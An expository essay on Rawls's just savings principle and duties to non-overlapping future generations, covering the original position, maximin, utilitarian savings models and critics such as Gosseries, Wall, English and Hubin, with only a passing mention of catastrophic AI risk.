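# Rawls's just savings principle: duties to later generations who cannot reciprocate, and what they imply for catastrophic AI risk

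## Rawls's original position and the ideas the savings problem rests on

Justice between generations concerns what people alive at one time owe to people who live later. John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971 and later revised, was among the first to build this question into a general theory of justice. He thought it was a severe test for any ethical theory, and perhaps one that none could pass. He held that each generation must do its share to give later ones the means to run just institutions. The just savings principle is his rule for how much each generation must save. A generation can hand on dangers as well as capital, so the same reasoning may apply to the risk of catastrophe, including catastrophe from artificial intelligence.

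### The original position

Rawls took up the social contract tradition of Locke, Rousseau and Kant and made it more abstract. The parties to his contract choose principles of justice, rather than agreeing to join a particular society or obey a particular government. These principles apply to what he calls the basic structure of society, meaning the constitution, the economic system and the other main institutions that shape people's prospects from birth. The parties choose them in the original position, an imagined situation that anyone can enter at any time by arguing under its restrictions.

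One objection is that an imaginary contract binds nobody. Samuel Freeman's *Original Position*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, replies that Rawls never meant the contract to create new obligations. He meant it to help people work out what follows from convictions about fairness that they already hold. If they reject those convictions, the argument gives them no reason to accept its conclusions.

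The main restriction is the veil of ignorance, behind which the parties do not know their class, wealth, talents, religion or plans for life, or even whether they enjoy taking risks. Rawls withholds this knowledge so that no one can tailor the principles to his own case. A man who knew he was rich, for example, might propose treating welfare taxes as unjust, but if he knew he was poor, he would probably propose the opposite.

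The parties also do not know how rich or advanced their society is, or which generation they belong to. Rawls added these further limits on knowledge partly because generations can have conflicting interests in the rate of saving and the conservation of natural resources. The parties still have a general understanding of economics, psychology and how institutions work. They have no basis for bargaining, because none of them knows which terms would favor them. Since they all have the same information and reason equally well, an argument that convinces one convinces everyone, so Rawls can treat the agreement as the choice of a single person picked at random.

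The parties in the original position do not know their own aims, so Rawls has them rank principles by the share of primary goods they could expect under each. Primary goods are things a person has reason to want whatever else he wants. The chief ones that society distributes are rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions of self-respect.

Rawls assumes mutual disinterest, meaning that each party seeks the largest share for himself and takes no interest in how the others fare. He compares this to a game in which every player wants as many points as possible but doesn't care about beating the others. Freeman, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the later Rawls's comparison with trustees, who would fail in their duty if they gave away a client's interests out of kindness to someone else's client. The assumption applies only to the parties in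 the thought experiment. Once the veil lifts, a person may find that he cares more about his children or his church than about himself.

A theory of justice could start from benevolent parties, but it would then have to specify how benevolent they are. Freeman asks whether they should care half as much about others as about themselves, or a fifth as much, and finds no clear answer. Rawls preferred to assume as little as possible about human sympathy and to rely on the parties' ignorance of their own positions, since a person who might turn out to occupy any position has to consider how life goes in all of them. He admitted that this combination fails in one case, saving.

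The parties also assume what Rawls calls strict compliance, meaning that everyone will follow whatever principles the parties adopt. They must still take human psychology into account and avoid any agreement they could keep only with great difficulty, a consideration Rawls calls the strains of commitment. Strict compliance is a familiar idealisation among contemporaries, but it is a much larger one between generations, because "everyone" then includes people who died long ago and people whom nobody alive will meet.

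### The two principles and their order

Rawls argues that the parties would choose two principles. The first gives each person an equal right to the most extensive system of basic liberties that all can share, such as liberty of conscience, freedom of speech and the right to vote. The second permits social and economic inequalities only if positions of advantage are open to all under fair equality of opportunity and the inequalities work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. This last condition is the difference principle.

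The parties' reasoning starts from equal shares of the primary goods, because no party has grounds to expect more or reason to accept less. But some inequalities, such as higher pay that draws people into long training, may leave everybody better off than equality would, and people without envy have no reason to refuse these. Rawls says that those who gain least have a kind of veto, so the better off must be able to justify their larger share to them.

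*Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth* (Picchio, 2024) illustrates the difference principle with three distributions between a less and a more advantaged group: 3 and 3, 4 and 6, and 5 and 12. Both unequal distributions are acceptable because the poorer group gets 4 or 5, where equality would give it 3. A distribution of 2 and 20 would fail, although its total is the largest. Picchio reads Rawls's later work as also allowing a society to stop at 4 and 6 if reaching 5 and 12 would take more work than its members want to do. The difference principle governs how people share what they produce and does not require them to produce as much as they can.

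Rawls ranks his principles in a strict order, which he calls lexical, so each one applies only once those before it are satisfied. Liberty comes first, then fair opportunity, then the difference principle, and all of these come before efficiency or the total sum of advantages. A government may not take away a minority's voting rights to raise wages, however large the raise. The order applies in full only where a society is able to make the basic liberties effective. Elsewhere, Rawls accepts limits on those liberties, but only so far as the limits help bring about conditions in which they are no longer needed. The just savings principle, Picchio explains, limits the difference principle and ranks below liberty and fair opportunity.

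### The maximin rule

Rawls supports the choice of the two principles with the maximin rule, which comes from the theory of decisions under uncertainty. A person who follows this rule compares options by their worst possible outcomes and takes the one whose worst outcome is best. Rawls illustrates the rule with a table of gains and losses in which the person chooses the row but has no influence over the column.

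| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 | Worst outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | −7 | 8 | 12 | −7 |
| Second | −8 | 7 | 14 | −8 |
| Third | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

The maximin rule selects the third decision because it guarantees a gain of at least 500 dollars, while the others could lose 700 or 800.

The economist John Harsanyi argued that people with no information about the odds should treat all outcomes as equally likely and choose the option with the highest average utility. Behind the veil, this means assuming an equal chance of occupying each position in society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this assumption leads to the principle of average utility instead of Rawls's two principles.

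In the table above, the two methods happen to agree because the third row also has the highest average, about 6.3 against 4.3 for each of the others. If the 12 in the first row becomes 24, that row's average rises to about 8.3. Harsanyi's chooser then switches to the first row, while the maximin chooser stays with the third.

Rawls did not think the maximin rule was a good guide to most decisions. He gives an example that makes it look absurd. Suppose one option pays either nothing or *n*, and another pays either 1/*n* or 1. The maximin rule always favours the second option. With *n* at a million, that means giving up a possible million to avoid the risk of missing a millionth. He therefore names three features that a situation should have before the rule becomes plausible:

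1. The person choosing cannot estimate the probabilities, or can do so only very insecurely.
2. He cares very little about what he might gain above the minimum that the rule guarantees him.
3. The options he rejects have outcomes that he could hardly accept.

Rawls argues that the original position has all three features to a high degree. The veil of ignorance removes any basis for estimating the odds. The two principles guarantee a satisfactory minimum, including liberties that nobody would want to risk for the chance of more money. Some rival principles, especially the principle of utility, might in some conditions permit serious losses of liberty for a few if the total benefit were large enough.

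The first feature, ignorance of the odds, is the easiest to attack, since Harsanyi would deny that it is a reason to leave probabilities out. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls later gave it a minor role and based the argument on the other two. On that version, partial knowledge of the odds would not be enough to make the gamble reasonable.

The argument also does not depend on the parties being timid. They do not know their own attitude to risk, and they can never repeat or renegotiate the choice. Freeman points out that even a keen gambler has reason for caution, because he might be born into a repressive society that gives him no opportunity to gamble. This seems a good reply to the charge of timidity, but the argument still depends heavily on the second feature. A cautious choice would be harder to defend if the guaranteed minimum were miserable, or if much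 that people care about lay above it.

### Reciprocity and the circumstances of justice

Rawls calls the difference principle a principle of reciprocity, in a more specific sense than the everyday one of returning favours. *Justice Across Generations* (Gentile and Sacconi, 2026) sets out his later account, in which reciprocity lies between mutual advantage and an impartial altruism directed at the common good. Terms of cooperation are reciprocal when they benefit everyone relative to a fair starting point, which is equality in the argument for the difference principle.

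Reciprocity differs from mutual advantage in its starting point. Rawls discusses a case from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, in which a pianist named Luke and a trumpeter named Matthew must divide the evenings on which each may play. Matthew would rather they both played at once than that neither did, whereas Luke would prefer silence. Matthew can therefore threaten to play regardless, and Braithwaite's method gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Such an agreement can leave both men better off than open conflict would, which is all that mutual advantage requires. Rawls objects that the division reflects Matthew's power to threaten, and that a fair division needs a morally acceptable starting point.

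Altruism requires more of people than reciprocity does. An impartial altruist will accept a lasting loss whenever others gain more from it, while reciprocity does not require anyone to accept such a loss for that reason alone.

Cooperation presupposes certain conditions, which Rawls, following David Hume, calls the circumstances of justice. Some are facts about the world. Many people live at the same time in the same territory, with powers similar enough that no one can dominate the rest, and each is open to attack or obstruction by others. Resources are moderately scarce, with too little to satisfy everyone but enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Other conditions concern the people themselves, who have different plans of life, competing claims on resources, and limited knowledge and judgement. Without such conditions, questions of justice do not arise. Rawls gives the example of an association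 of saints who all work selflessly for one religious ideal, and says they would have no disputes about justice.

Several of these conditions, read literally, hold only among people who are alive at the same time. Overlapping generations are alive together for a time, so benefits can pass in both directions. For example, parents pay for their children's schooling, and the children may later support them in old age. Non-overlapping generations, such as people living in 2026 and people living in 2326, never coexist. The savings problem is hardest between non-overlapping generations, which are the main concern here.

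Gentile and Sacconi observe that because time runs in only one direction, generations that do not overlap cannot have mutual exchange or the shared vulnerability that is one of the circumstances of justice. People today can use up resources or leave behind dangers that shape life in 2326, but people in 2326 will be unable to retaliate or offer anything in return for restraint.

Rawls regarded this as a natural fact, neither just nor unjust in itself, and thought justice applied to how institutions deal with it. He acknowledged that it fits oddly with reciprocity, which normally involves each side giving the other a fair return. Picchio quotes his 1971 remark that no generation gives anything back to the earlier ones whose saving it has enjoyed. Joseph Addison joked about the same difficulty in the early eighteenth century. In his story, an old college Fellow, pressed to support something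 for the good of his successors, complained that he was always doing things for posterity and would like to see posterity do something for him.

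## What the just savings principle requires

Rawls never gave an exact formula for the just savings principle. In *A Theory of Justice* he wrote that nobody could, at least for now, set precise limits on the rate of saving, though people could recognise some rates as clearly mistaken. He was more definite about why a society should save, when it may stop, and how the duty to save ranks against the other principles of justice.

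### What counts as saving

For Rawls, a generation saves when it sets aside real capital instead of consuming it. This capital includes machinery and other means of production, as well as learning and education. It also includes the knowledge, culture, techniques and skills that make just institutions possible and secure the fair value of liberty. Liberty has its fair value when citizens with similar gifts and motivation have about the same chance of influencing politics, whether they are rich or poor. A country can therefore save by training judges and teachers as well as by building railways.

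In *Theories of intergenerational justice*, Gosseries (2008) says that a generation as a whole saves if it passes on more capital than it inherited and "dissaves" if it passes on less. A generation can therefore invest a great deal and still save nothing. If machines and buildings worth 30 units wear out in its lifetime and it invests exactly 30 to replace them, it passes on as much capital as it inherited.

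Gosseries counts environmental and institutional assets as capital too, but leaves aside how much a gain in one kind can make up for a loss in another. Rawls also said little about this. According to Picchio, the philosopher D. Clayton Hubin first pointed out that Rawls neglected the conservation of natural resources. The savings principle doesn't settle whether a generation that leaves more factories but poorer soil has met its duty. Given the purpose of saving, though, a generation would clearly fail in its duty if it used up something that just institutions cannot do without.

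### The two phases of saving

The parties behind the veil of ignorance do not know whether their society is rich or poor, so a single rate of saving would be of little use to them. They choose a savings schedule, which Rawls later describes as a rule for what fraction of its product a society saves at each level of wealth. He expects the fraction to be lower for poor societies, because saving hurts them more. If a society with an income of 1,000 dollars per person saves 5 percent, each person gives up 50 dollars, which may have to come out of food. A society with an income of 20,000 dollars per person could save 15 percent and still have 17,000 dollars per person to spend.

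The fraction eventually stops rising. In *Are generational savings unjust?*, Gaspart and Gosseries (2007) divide Rawls's account into an accumulation phase and a steady state. In the accumulation phase, each generation must add to the capital it received. The steady state begins once just institutions are firmly in place, and justice then requires no net saving. People must still repair what wears out and pass on their knowledge to the young, because institutions such as courts need people who can run them.

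Rawls holds that average income in the steady state need not be very high in absolute terms, and that justice does not require early generations to save merely so that later ones have more money. He thinks people want meaningful work in free association with others, within just institutions, and that this does not require great wealth. Beyond some point, he expects wealth to become a hindrance, or even a temptation to indulgence and emptiness.

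Rawls later connected this view with John Stuart Mill's stationary state, in which capital and population have stopped growing. Earlier economists had mostly dreaded the end of growth, but Mill argued in the nineteenth century that such a society could still improve, for example in its culture and in how it shared its wealth. Picchio quotes Rawls as saying that a theory of justice should not rule out such a society. In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls said that he followed Mill in taking the purpose of saving to be a just basic structure, and that once this is in place, real saving may no longer be necessary.

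Picchio classes the principle as sufficientarian for this reason. Sufficientarians hold that justice entitles people to enough, but not to more. Here "enough" means the material base that just institutions need, so a generation born into the steady state cannot complain that its parents failed to make it richer than they were.

It is less clear whether a society above the threshold may use up the excess. Suppose just institutions need 5 units of capital and a generation inherits 8. Rawls says that a society in the steady state must maintain its just institutions and preserve their material base, which suggests that this generation could consume the other 3. But Gosseries reads him as requiring each generation to pass on at least as much as it inherited, which would forbid this. Rawls also says that every generation must preserve the gains of culture and civilisation, so the stricter reading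 seems right for those gains, even if it is wrong for physical capital such as factories.

### Its rank and the social minimum

Rawls wrote the savings principle into the difference principle as a condition, with the words "consistent with the just savings principle". Picchio observes that the condition is missing from the restatement in Rawls's *Justice as Fairness*, though that book still discusses saving. Daniel Attas, in *A Transgenerational Difference Principle* (2009), gives a reason for treating just saving as a clause of the difference principle rather than as a separate principle.

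The savings principle ranks above the difference principle, so the poorest people alive may not raise their incomes by consuming the capital that later just institutions will need. A government also may not speed up investment by assigning people to the most productive jobs or by closing universities to the poor, because liberty and fair opportunity rank above the savings principle.

The savings requirement also helps to fix the social minimum, the income, including government transfers, below which no one should fall. Rawls explains why the difference principle would not raise this minimum so far that everyone had nearly the same income. If taxes on spending pay for the transfers, a higher minimum needs higher taxes. Eventually either the society can no longer make the savings it owes, or the taxes damage the economy so much that the poorest begin to lose by them. The right minimum lies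 at whichever of these points comes first. For example, if a society produces 100 and owes 10 in savings, a more generous minimum is unjust if the society can pay for it only by saving 7.

Under Rawls's principle, the poor of each generation bear part of the burden of saving, though they need not invest anything themselves. Rawls says they normally contribute by accepting policies that require them to forgo immediate gains. He therefore defines the rate of saving from the standpoint of the least advantaged in every generation, so that none of them can complain that another group failed to do its part.

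The ranking limits how much a generation can be required to save, as well as how little it may save. Rawls discusses John Maynard Keynes's account of the nineteenth century, when great inequality put money into the hands of a new capitalist class who preferred investing it to spending it. Keynes thought that capital could not have built up so rapidly in a more equal society. Rawls denies that the wealth of later generations justified the hardships of Victorian workers. He points out that Keynes's case can rest instead on the claim that the workers themselves would have been even worse off under any other arrangement. Rawls's rule is that an excessive rate of saving is acceptable only if, on balance, it eases the burden of the people who bear it.

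### Why the difference principle alone forbids saving

Rawls needed a separate principle because the difference principle, applied across generations, would prevent any saving from starting. The first generation inherits no savings, so it is likely to be the poorest. Saving would make it poorer still, and later generations cannot compensate it. In Picchio's example, the numbers stand for levels of income and wealth, and a society reaches its steady state in the third generation.

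| Policy | First generation | Second | Third | All later ones | Worst-off generation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No saving | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Saving until the steady state | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

A person who judges these policies by the position of the worst off looks only at the last column and chooses no saving, even though everybody from the second generation onwards would do better under the other policy. The choice would be the same if the 5s were 500s.

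Economists found this result when they used maximin to choose between paths of growth. HET Website's *Intertemporal Justice*, a guide to the economic literature, traces it to Jan Tinbergen in 1960 and Robert Solow in 1974. If population and technology stay the same, the best rate of saving under maximin is zero. A growing population would need some investment to maintain the amount of capital per person. Technical progress makes later generations richer without any saving, which gives early ones a reason to run capital down. Much of the work after Solow concerns paths that keep consumption constant across generations, but a society that starts poor on such a path stays poor. Rawls wrote in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* that unmodified maximin would lead either to no saving at all or to too little to improve social conditions.

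The result is weaker when generations overlap. Edmund Phelps and J. G. Riley, in *Rawlsian Growth* (1978), studied an economy in which people save when they are young and receive part of the benefit when they are old. Net saving can then be positive because the next generation can share some of its gains with the people who saved (HET Website). But this allows saving only to the extent that savers are repaid, whereas Rawls wanted to justify saving that no one repays.

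### The utilitarian alternative

Utilitarians, by contrast, judge policies by the total wellbeing they produce, so they can easily justify a sacrifice by the poor first generation but have difficulty saying when the sacrifices should stop. In the talk *The good news about just saving*, Mogensen describes Rawls's theory as largely a response to the utilitarian economics of saving that Frank Ramsey began in 1928.

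Gosseries explains the basic reasoning with a bag of seeds. People can eat the seeds now, or sow some and have many more to eat later. If a seed eaten later counts as much as a seed eaten today, sowing is nearly always better. The main reason to sow less is that people benefit less from extra food when they already have plenty, so extra harvests matter less to rich descendants. How much a society should save depends on how quickly the benefit of extra food declines.

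Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, works through a simple version of Ramsey's model. Capital *K* produces an output of *αK* each year, and society divides the output between consumption *c* and new capital. The wellbeing that people get from consumption is

*U(c) = c*<sup>1−θ</sup>*/(1 − θ)*, with *θ* greater than 1.

The number *θ* measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as a person consumes more. If *θ* is 1.5, a person whose consumption doubles gets about 35 percent as much wellbeing from one more unit as he did before. The planner adds up wellbeing over an endless future and gives every date the same weight.

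The best saving rate follows in a few steps. A unit of output saved today grows at the rate *α*. On the best path, the planner must gain nothing by moving a little more consumption from now to later, so the value of extra consumption has to fall at the same rate *α*. That value falls by *θ* percent whenever consumption rises by 1 percent, which means that consumption must grow at the rate *α/θ*. Capital must grow at this rate too. If society saves a fraction *s* of its output, capital grows at the rate *sα*. So *sα = α/θ*, and

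*s = 1/θ*.

The savings rate depends only on *θ*, not on the productivity of capital. Arrow cites estimates of 1.5 or less for *θ*, which imply that society should save at least two thirds of its output, or 80 percent if *θ* is 1.25. Ramsey admitted that his rule led to rates "greatly in excess of that which anyone would normally suggest". Arrow calls the strain on the present generation incredible and unacceptable.

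Arrow gives another argument, adapted from the economist Tjalling Koopmans, that relies on much weaker assumptions than this model. Suppose only the first generation can invest, and each unit of income it gives up produces a small benefit in every later period forever. The benefits of each unit add up without limit, while the first generation's loss is finite, so however much it has already invested, short of its whole income, it ought to invest more.

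Arrow concludes that people must be allowed some pure time preference, which means counting a benefit for less simply because it comes later. He tentatively suggests a rate of about 1 percent a year. In the model above, time preference at a rate *ρ* changes the saving rate to *(α − ρ)/(θα)*. If capital returns 5 percent a year and *θ* is 1.5, a 1 percent rate of time preference lowers the required saving only from 67 percent to about 53 percent.

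Rawls had rejected this remedy in 1971. He thought that when people live is no reason to count their claims for less, and that people who discount the future in this way are taking advantage of having been born first. He accepted that a discount could make utilitarian results more plausible, but thought it only softened the effects of a mistaken principle. He kept the equal weights and gave up the aim of maximising a total. Once saving has a definite target, benefits beyond it create no duty to save, so the endless future benefits in Koopmans's example no longer create an endless demand.

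Rawls answers the question of how much a society should save more fully than how fast. A society that has just institutions owes no further growth, which removes the worst of the utilitarian demands. But a very poor society may be far from that target, and the target does not determine whether it should get there in three generations or ten. Rawls says only that the burden should be fair at each stage. Whether the parties would choose a gentle schedule depends on how they reason, and Mogensen doubts that Rawls showed in his later work that they would.

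### Whether a just society may go on saving

Rawls permits people in the steady state to save more than justice requires, for example for grand projects. Gaspart and Gosseries argue that this is too lenient, and that Rawlsians should regard saving in the steady state as unfair in principle, just as they do dissaving. Gosseries (2005), in *The egalitarian case against Brundtland's sustainability*, sums up the rule as "neither less, nor more".

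Saving in the accumulation phase harms the poorest generation, but Gaspart and Gosseries justify it by the priority of equal liberty, since people need a certain level of wealth before they can run institutions that protect their liberties. Gosseries adds that this argument depends partly on evidence, and would be stronger if richer democracies were more likely to stay democratic. In their view, once just institutions are secure, liberty no longer gives a reason to save, and the difference principle applies instead.

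Suppose a generation in the steady state inherits 100 and could either pass on 110 or give the extra 10 to its own poorest members. If it saves the 10, those people end up worse off than they had to be, for the sake of successors who would have been no worse off than they were. Gosseries admits that it sounds absurd to accuse frugal parents of injustice, but he answers that the victims are the least well-off members of the parents' own generation.

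The rule has exceptions. If people could foresee an earthquake that would strike only the next generation, Gosseries thinks they would have to save to compensate for it. Gaspart and Gosseries also accept that some growth is compatible with maximin. Growth from an invention that left the poor no worse off would presumably qualify.

Vrousalis (2014), in *Gosseries on Intergenerational Savings*, disputes both the interpretation of Rawls and the plausibility of the view. The objection does seem too broad for private saving. Rawls holds that if the background institutions are just, any distribution that results from them is also just. A couple who live cheaply to pay for their daughter's training are using their own fair share, and inheritance taxes are meant to prevent large fortunes from building up over time.

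Public saving is harder to defend. Rawls imagines a separate representative body that may approve public spending beyond what justice requires, but only if its members agree, unanimously or nearly so, on how to share the cost. He doesn't discuss saving here, but the procedure would suit his grand projects well. The poorest citizens could refuse to pay for a project, and if they agreed to it they could hardly complain of injustice. Without such an agreement, a government has a weak case for funding growth with money that could have raised the social minimum, because the difference principle gives way only to the saving that justice requires, which is zero in the steady state. Gaspart and Gosseries seem to be right on this point. Picchio argues, to the contrary, that the parties would choose a principle of continual growth.

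### Whether just saving undermines the difference principle

In *Just Savings and the Difference Principle* (2017), Steven Wall instead questions the accumulation phase, arguing that the reasons for accepting the savings principle are also reasons for rejecting the difference principle in favour of something less egalitarian.

Wall reads the savings principle as prioritarian. Prioritarians think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but that a large enough gain to better-off people can still outweigh a small loss to worse-off ones. In Picchio's example, the first generation loses 1 by saving, and the next two generations gain 1 and 3. Even if the loss counts three times as much as the gains, the gains outweigh it by 4 to 3, and every later generation gains another 3.

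The same reasoning causes trouble when applied to people who live at the same time. The weights that justified saving would also justify a policy that changed the shares of three groups in one society from 2 each to 1, 3 and 5. The difference principle forbids such a policy. Wall thinks Rawls can avoid this conflict only if the difference principle itself follows from prioritarian justice under certain factual conditions. But then the principle would lose its force wherever those conditions did not hold.

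Picchio replies that the difference principle rests on reciprocity and only superficially resembles prioritarianism. A group whose share falls from 2 under equality to 1 does not gain from the inequality, so reciprocity rules the policy out. This defends the difference principle but does little to explain saving, because the first generation's share also falls from 2 to 1.

Gaspart and Gosseries offer a better reply. Wall's argument works if saving takes income from the poor to give the rich a larger gain in income. On their account, early generations give up income so that later people can have equal basic liberties, which Rawls ranks above any gain in income. This justification doesn't require adding up gains, and it doesn't carry over to the three groups in the example, whose liberties are the same under either policy.

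However, if liberty always came before income, this reply would seem to justify very harsh saving by early generations, provided that it brought just institutions sooner. Rawls wanted the poor to save less. He also expected that the strict ranking of liberty over income would often not yet hold in the early stages of development. That allows early generations to save less, but it also means that the priority of liberty cannot be the whole argument for saving during the accumulation phase. Rawls can add that everyone has a natural duty to help bring about just institutions, and that the savings principle sets each generation's share of this work. Even so, setting that share requires weighing the hardship of early savers against the delay for their successors, and Wall is right that the difference principle provides no way to do that.

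### Who should save

Jane English, who had studied with Rawls, thought the conflict with the difference principle was partly an illusion, created by comparing whole generations as though everyone in the earlier one were equally poor. In *Justice Between Generations* (1977), she proposed that the better off in each generation should save for the worst off in later ones, after doing what they can for the worst off of their own time. A landowner in 1800 might well be richer than a farm labourer in 1900, so a transfer from the landowner to the labourer takes nothing from the poorest.

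English expected this to produce slow growth, or none if the first generation's poor needed so much help that the second generation's poor ended up no better off than the first's had been. She thought this would be unusual, because inventions make later people richer without much sacrifice by anyone, and it takes far less work to oil a machine or write down a discovery than to produce it again. Her proposal also allows transfers from later generations to earlier ones, as when a government borrows to help the poor now and leaves the debt to richer future taxpayers.

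The proposal corrects an oversimplification, but it leaves less room for saving than it might appear to. In a society that already satisfies the difference principle, the government has raised taxes on the better off as far as doing so helps the poor. If it could collect more without harming the economy, the poorest people alive would have first claim on the money. If it could not, a further tax to fund saving would harm the economy and so the poor. The better off can still save voluntarily from what they keep. But public saving on any scale will usually reduce what the current poor could have had, which is why Rawls asks that they accept it.

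English and Rawls also disagree about what justice requires when the poor of an early generation are the poorest of any generation. English accepted that a society at subsistence level might never have a duty of justice to start the accumulation that leads to centuries of progress and culture, though its people might want that progress for other reasons. For Rawls this would be acceptable only if the society could have just institutions without accumulating anything. If it could not, English's proposal would leave its later members without secure liberties, the outcome he introduced the savings principle to prevent. Because his view demands more than hers in this case, he has to explain why parties who care only about their own shares would agree to it.

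## Why self-interested contemporaries would save nothing, and Rawls's first answer

Rawls conceded that, on his usual assumptions, the parties would agree to save nothing. His first remedy, in 1971, was to assume that the parties care about their descendants.

### The argument for zero saving

The argument has four premises:

1. The parties all belong to the same generation and know it, though they do not know which generation it is.
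2. The parties are mutually disinterested, so each wants only the largest share of primary goods for himself.
3. Saving costs the generation that saves, and benefits only people who live later.
4. Earlier generations have already saved or failed to save, and nothing the parties choose now can change that.

Suppose a generation inherits 5 units if its predecessors saved and 2 if they did not. Saving for its own successors would take 1 unit. The table shows what it has left to live on in each case.

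| The parties' choice | Earlier generations saved | Earlier generations did not save |
|---|---:|---:|
| Save | 4 | 1 |
| Do not save | 5 | 2 |

Not saving leaves the parties better off by 1 in both columns, so in decision theorists' terms it dominates saving. The parties do not know which column they are in, but knowing would not change their choice, and neither would their attitude to risk. A follower of the maximin rule prefers a worst outcome of 2 to a worst outcome of 1, and Harsanyi's chooser, who treats the columns as equally likely, prefers an average of 3.5 to one of 2.5. So the parties adopt the principle that nobody has a duty to save for posterity.

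Not knowing their class restrains the parties, because a rule that favours one class may hurt the class they turn out to belong to. Not knowing their generation doesn't restrain them in the same way, because no generation loses by its own refusal to save. People lose when their predecessors refuse, but the parties are not choosing for their predecessors.

This problem is separate from the conflict with the difference principle, because the dominance argument applies equally to a rich generation in the middle of history. Ranking a savings principle above the difference principle does not solve it, since Rawls still has to show why the parties would choose a savings principle.

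*The Savings Problem in the Original Position* (Brandstedt 2016) compares the parties' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. The comparison fits most generations in the example, which would live on 4 if everyone saved and on 2 if no one did. It doesn't fit the first generation, which inherits 2 in either case and would only lose by saving.

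### Why the parties are contemporaries

Rawls assumes that the parties belong to one generation, and he calls this the "present time of entry interpretation". In his list of the features of the original position, "time of entry" covers who takes part and when. In the version he adopts, living people can enter at any time once they have reached the age of reason. He also lists two alternatives. In one, everyone who ever lives enters at once, and in the other, everyone who could possibly live does.

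The phrase puzzled many of his readers. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare complained in 1973 that he had found no explanation of it. Partridge reports in *Rawls and Posterity* having read the whole book at least four times without finding the earlier argument that Rawls seemed to be referring to. Partridge therefore suggests one. Rawls describes a society as an association whose members cooperate for mutual benefit, and principles of justice as its basic terms. It is natural for the people who will cooperate on those terms to choose them, and those people are contemporaries.

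This explains why the parties might be contemporaries, but not why they should know it. Hubin (1976), in *Justice and Future Generations*, points out that who the parties are and what they know are separate matters, so Rawls could have had the veil of ignorance hide the fact that they are contemporaries. A party who proposed that nobody should save would then be taking a risk, because some of the others might be his predecessors, and the agreement would decide how much they left him. Hubin thinks this would give the same result as bringing all the generations together, without having to imagine such a meeting.

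### An assembly of everyone who will ever live

Rawls rejected that meeting in 1971, writing that it would "stretch fantasy too far" and that the original position would then no longer be a natural guide to intuition. He wanted people to reach the same principles whenever they took up the point of view of the original position.

This seems a weak objection to the assembly. Hubin points out that a meeting of everybody now alive is a fantasy too, and that one suitably ignorant person would be an even better guide to intuition. Cormack (2019), in *Contractualism and Intergenerational Justice*, cites Jane English's reply that the veil already makes people set aside their deepest values, which may be no easier than setting aside the fact that they are alive now. Cormack adds that the later Rawls described the parties as artificial creatures inside a "device of representation". Such a creature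 can represent someone born in 2326 as easily as someone born in 1926. According to Brandstedt, the political philosopher Brian Barry thought that both versions of the original position had the same difficulties, and that the assembly had the advantage of making them easier to see.

Barry's main argument for the assembly was moral. In an essay that Cormack quotes, he wrote that an early generation that knew its place in time would have the "whip-hand" over later ones. Nobody deserves to be born early, any more than they deserve to be born rich. Rawls hides people's wealth from them, so Barry thought he should also hide the fact that they are all contemporaries. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner warns that much more than saving is at stake. People are drawn to Rawls's kind of contract theory partly by concern about unequal bargaining power, and few relationships are more unequal than the one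 between the living and the unborn.

Cormack answers that the arbitrariness of birth dates does not settle who has claims of justice against whom. Someone could agree that date of birth should not affect a person's share among people who cooperate, and still deny that people who can never cooperate owe each other shares. This reply assumes that justice depends on cooperation, which Barry and Gardiner would not accept.

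A more serious problem is that the assembly might not vote for saving. Members who follow the maximin rule would reject it because it would leave the first generation with 1 instead of 2, which is also why the difference principle rules it out. Members who maximized the average over ten generations would choose saving, which gives 3.7 instead of 2, but Rawls rejects that way of reasoning. Cormack suspects that Rawls avoided the assembly partly because of this clash with the difference principle.

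Hubin fears the opposite result. Some generations may live after natural resources have run out, when no principle of justice could help them. A member who might belong to one of these generations would demand an impossibly strict rate of saving, so that more generations had adequate supplies and he was more likely to be in one of them. The assembly's choice would also change its own membership, because saving affects which people are born. Imagining the assembly does show what is unfair about letting early generations choose for themselves, but its supporters still have to show that its members would agree on a moderate amount of saving.

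### Heads of families

Rawls kept the premise that the parties are contemporaries but changed what they want. In the 1971 passage that Partridge quotes, the parties represent "continuing lines of claims", and their goodwill extends over at least two generations. Rawls usually pictured them as heads of families who want their nearest descendants to do well. He added that they need not be heads of families, as long as each party cares about someone in the next generation, different parties care about different people, and everyone in the next generation has someone who cares about him.

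Brandstedt points out that the parties are still mutually disinterested, because each head of a family cares about his own descendants and not about any other party's. He says that some commentators, and sometimes Rawls himself, have missed this.

In the example, saving costs a generation 1 and raises what its children inherit from 2 to 5. A party will now want to save if he values a gain to his children at more than a third of an equal gain to himself. How much justice requires them to save therefore depends on how strongly the parties love their descendants. Rawls had made the parties mutually disinterested partly to avoid having to specify how benevolent they are, but this answer raises that question again.

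He expected these limited attachments to protect distant generations as well. If people in the first generation care about the second and third, people in the second care about the third and fourth, and so on, their concerns overlap. The argument works fairly well for capital. A railway that people build for their grandchildren passes to their children first, and each generation has a reason to keep it in repair for the next.

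### A harm that skips two generations

A danger can also skip the nearest generations and harm only later ones. Suppose a generation can bury its toxic waste in cheap drums that will hold for two generations and then leak. The drums benefit that generation by 1, do not harm its children or grandchildren, and harm its great-grandchildren by 10. Parties who care about no one beyond their grandchildren would permit the drums.

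The overlap between generations provides only partial protection. The children of those who buried the drums will care about the people the leak will hurt, because those people are their own grandchildren. If they know about the drums and can dig them up, they will probably pay to do so. The parties would then have to count that cost, because it falls on their children. But if nobody notices the drums, or if the damage cannot be prevented once they are buried, the children's concern will not protect their grandchildren. Partridge gives real examples of policies that might be safe for a generation or two and disastrous later, including releasing chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and disposing of radioactive waste.

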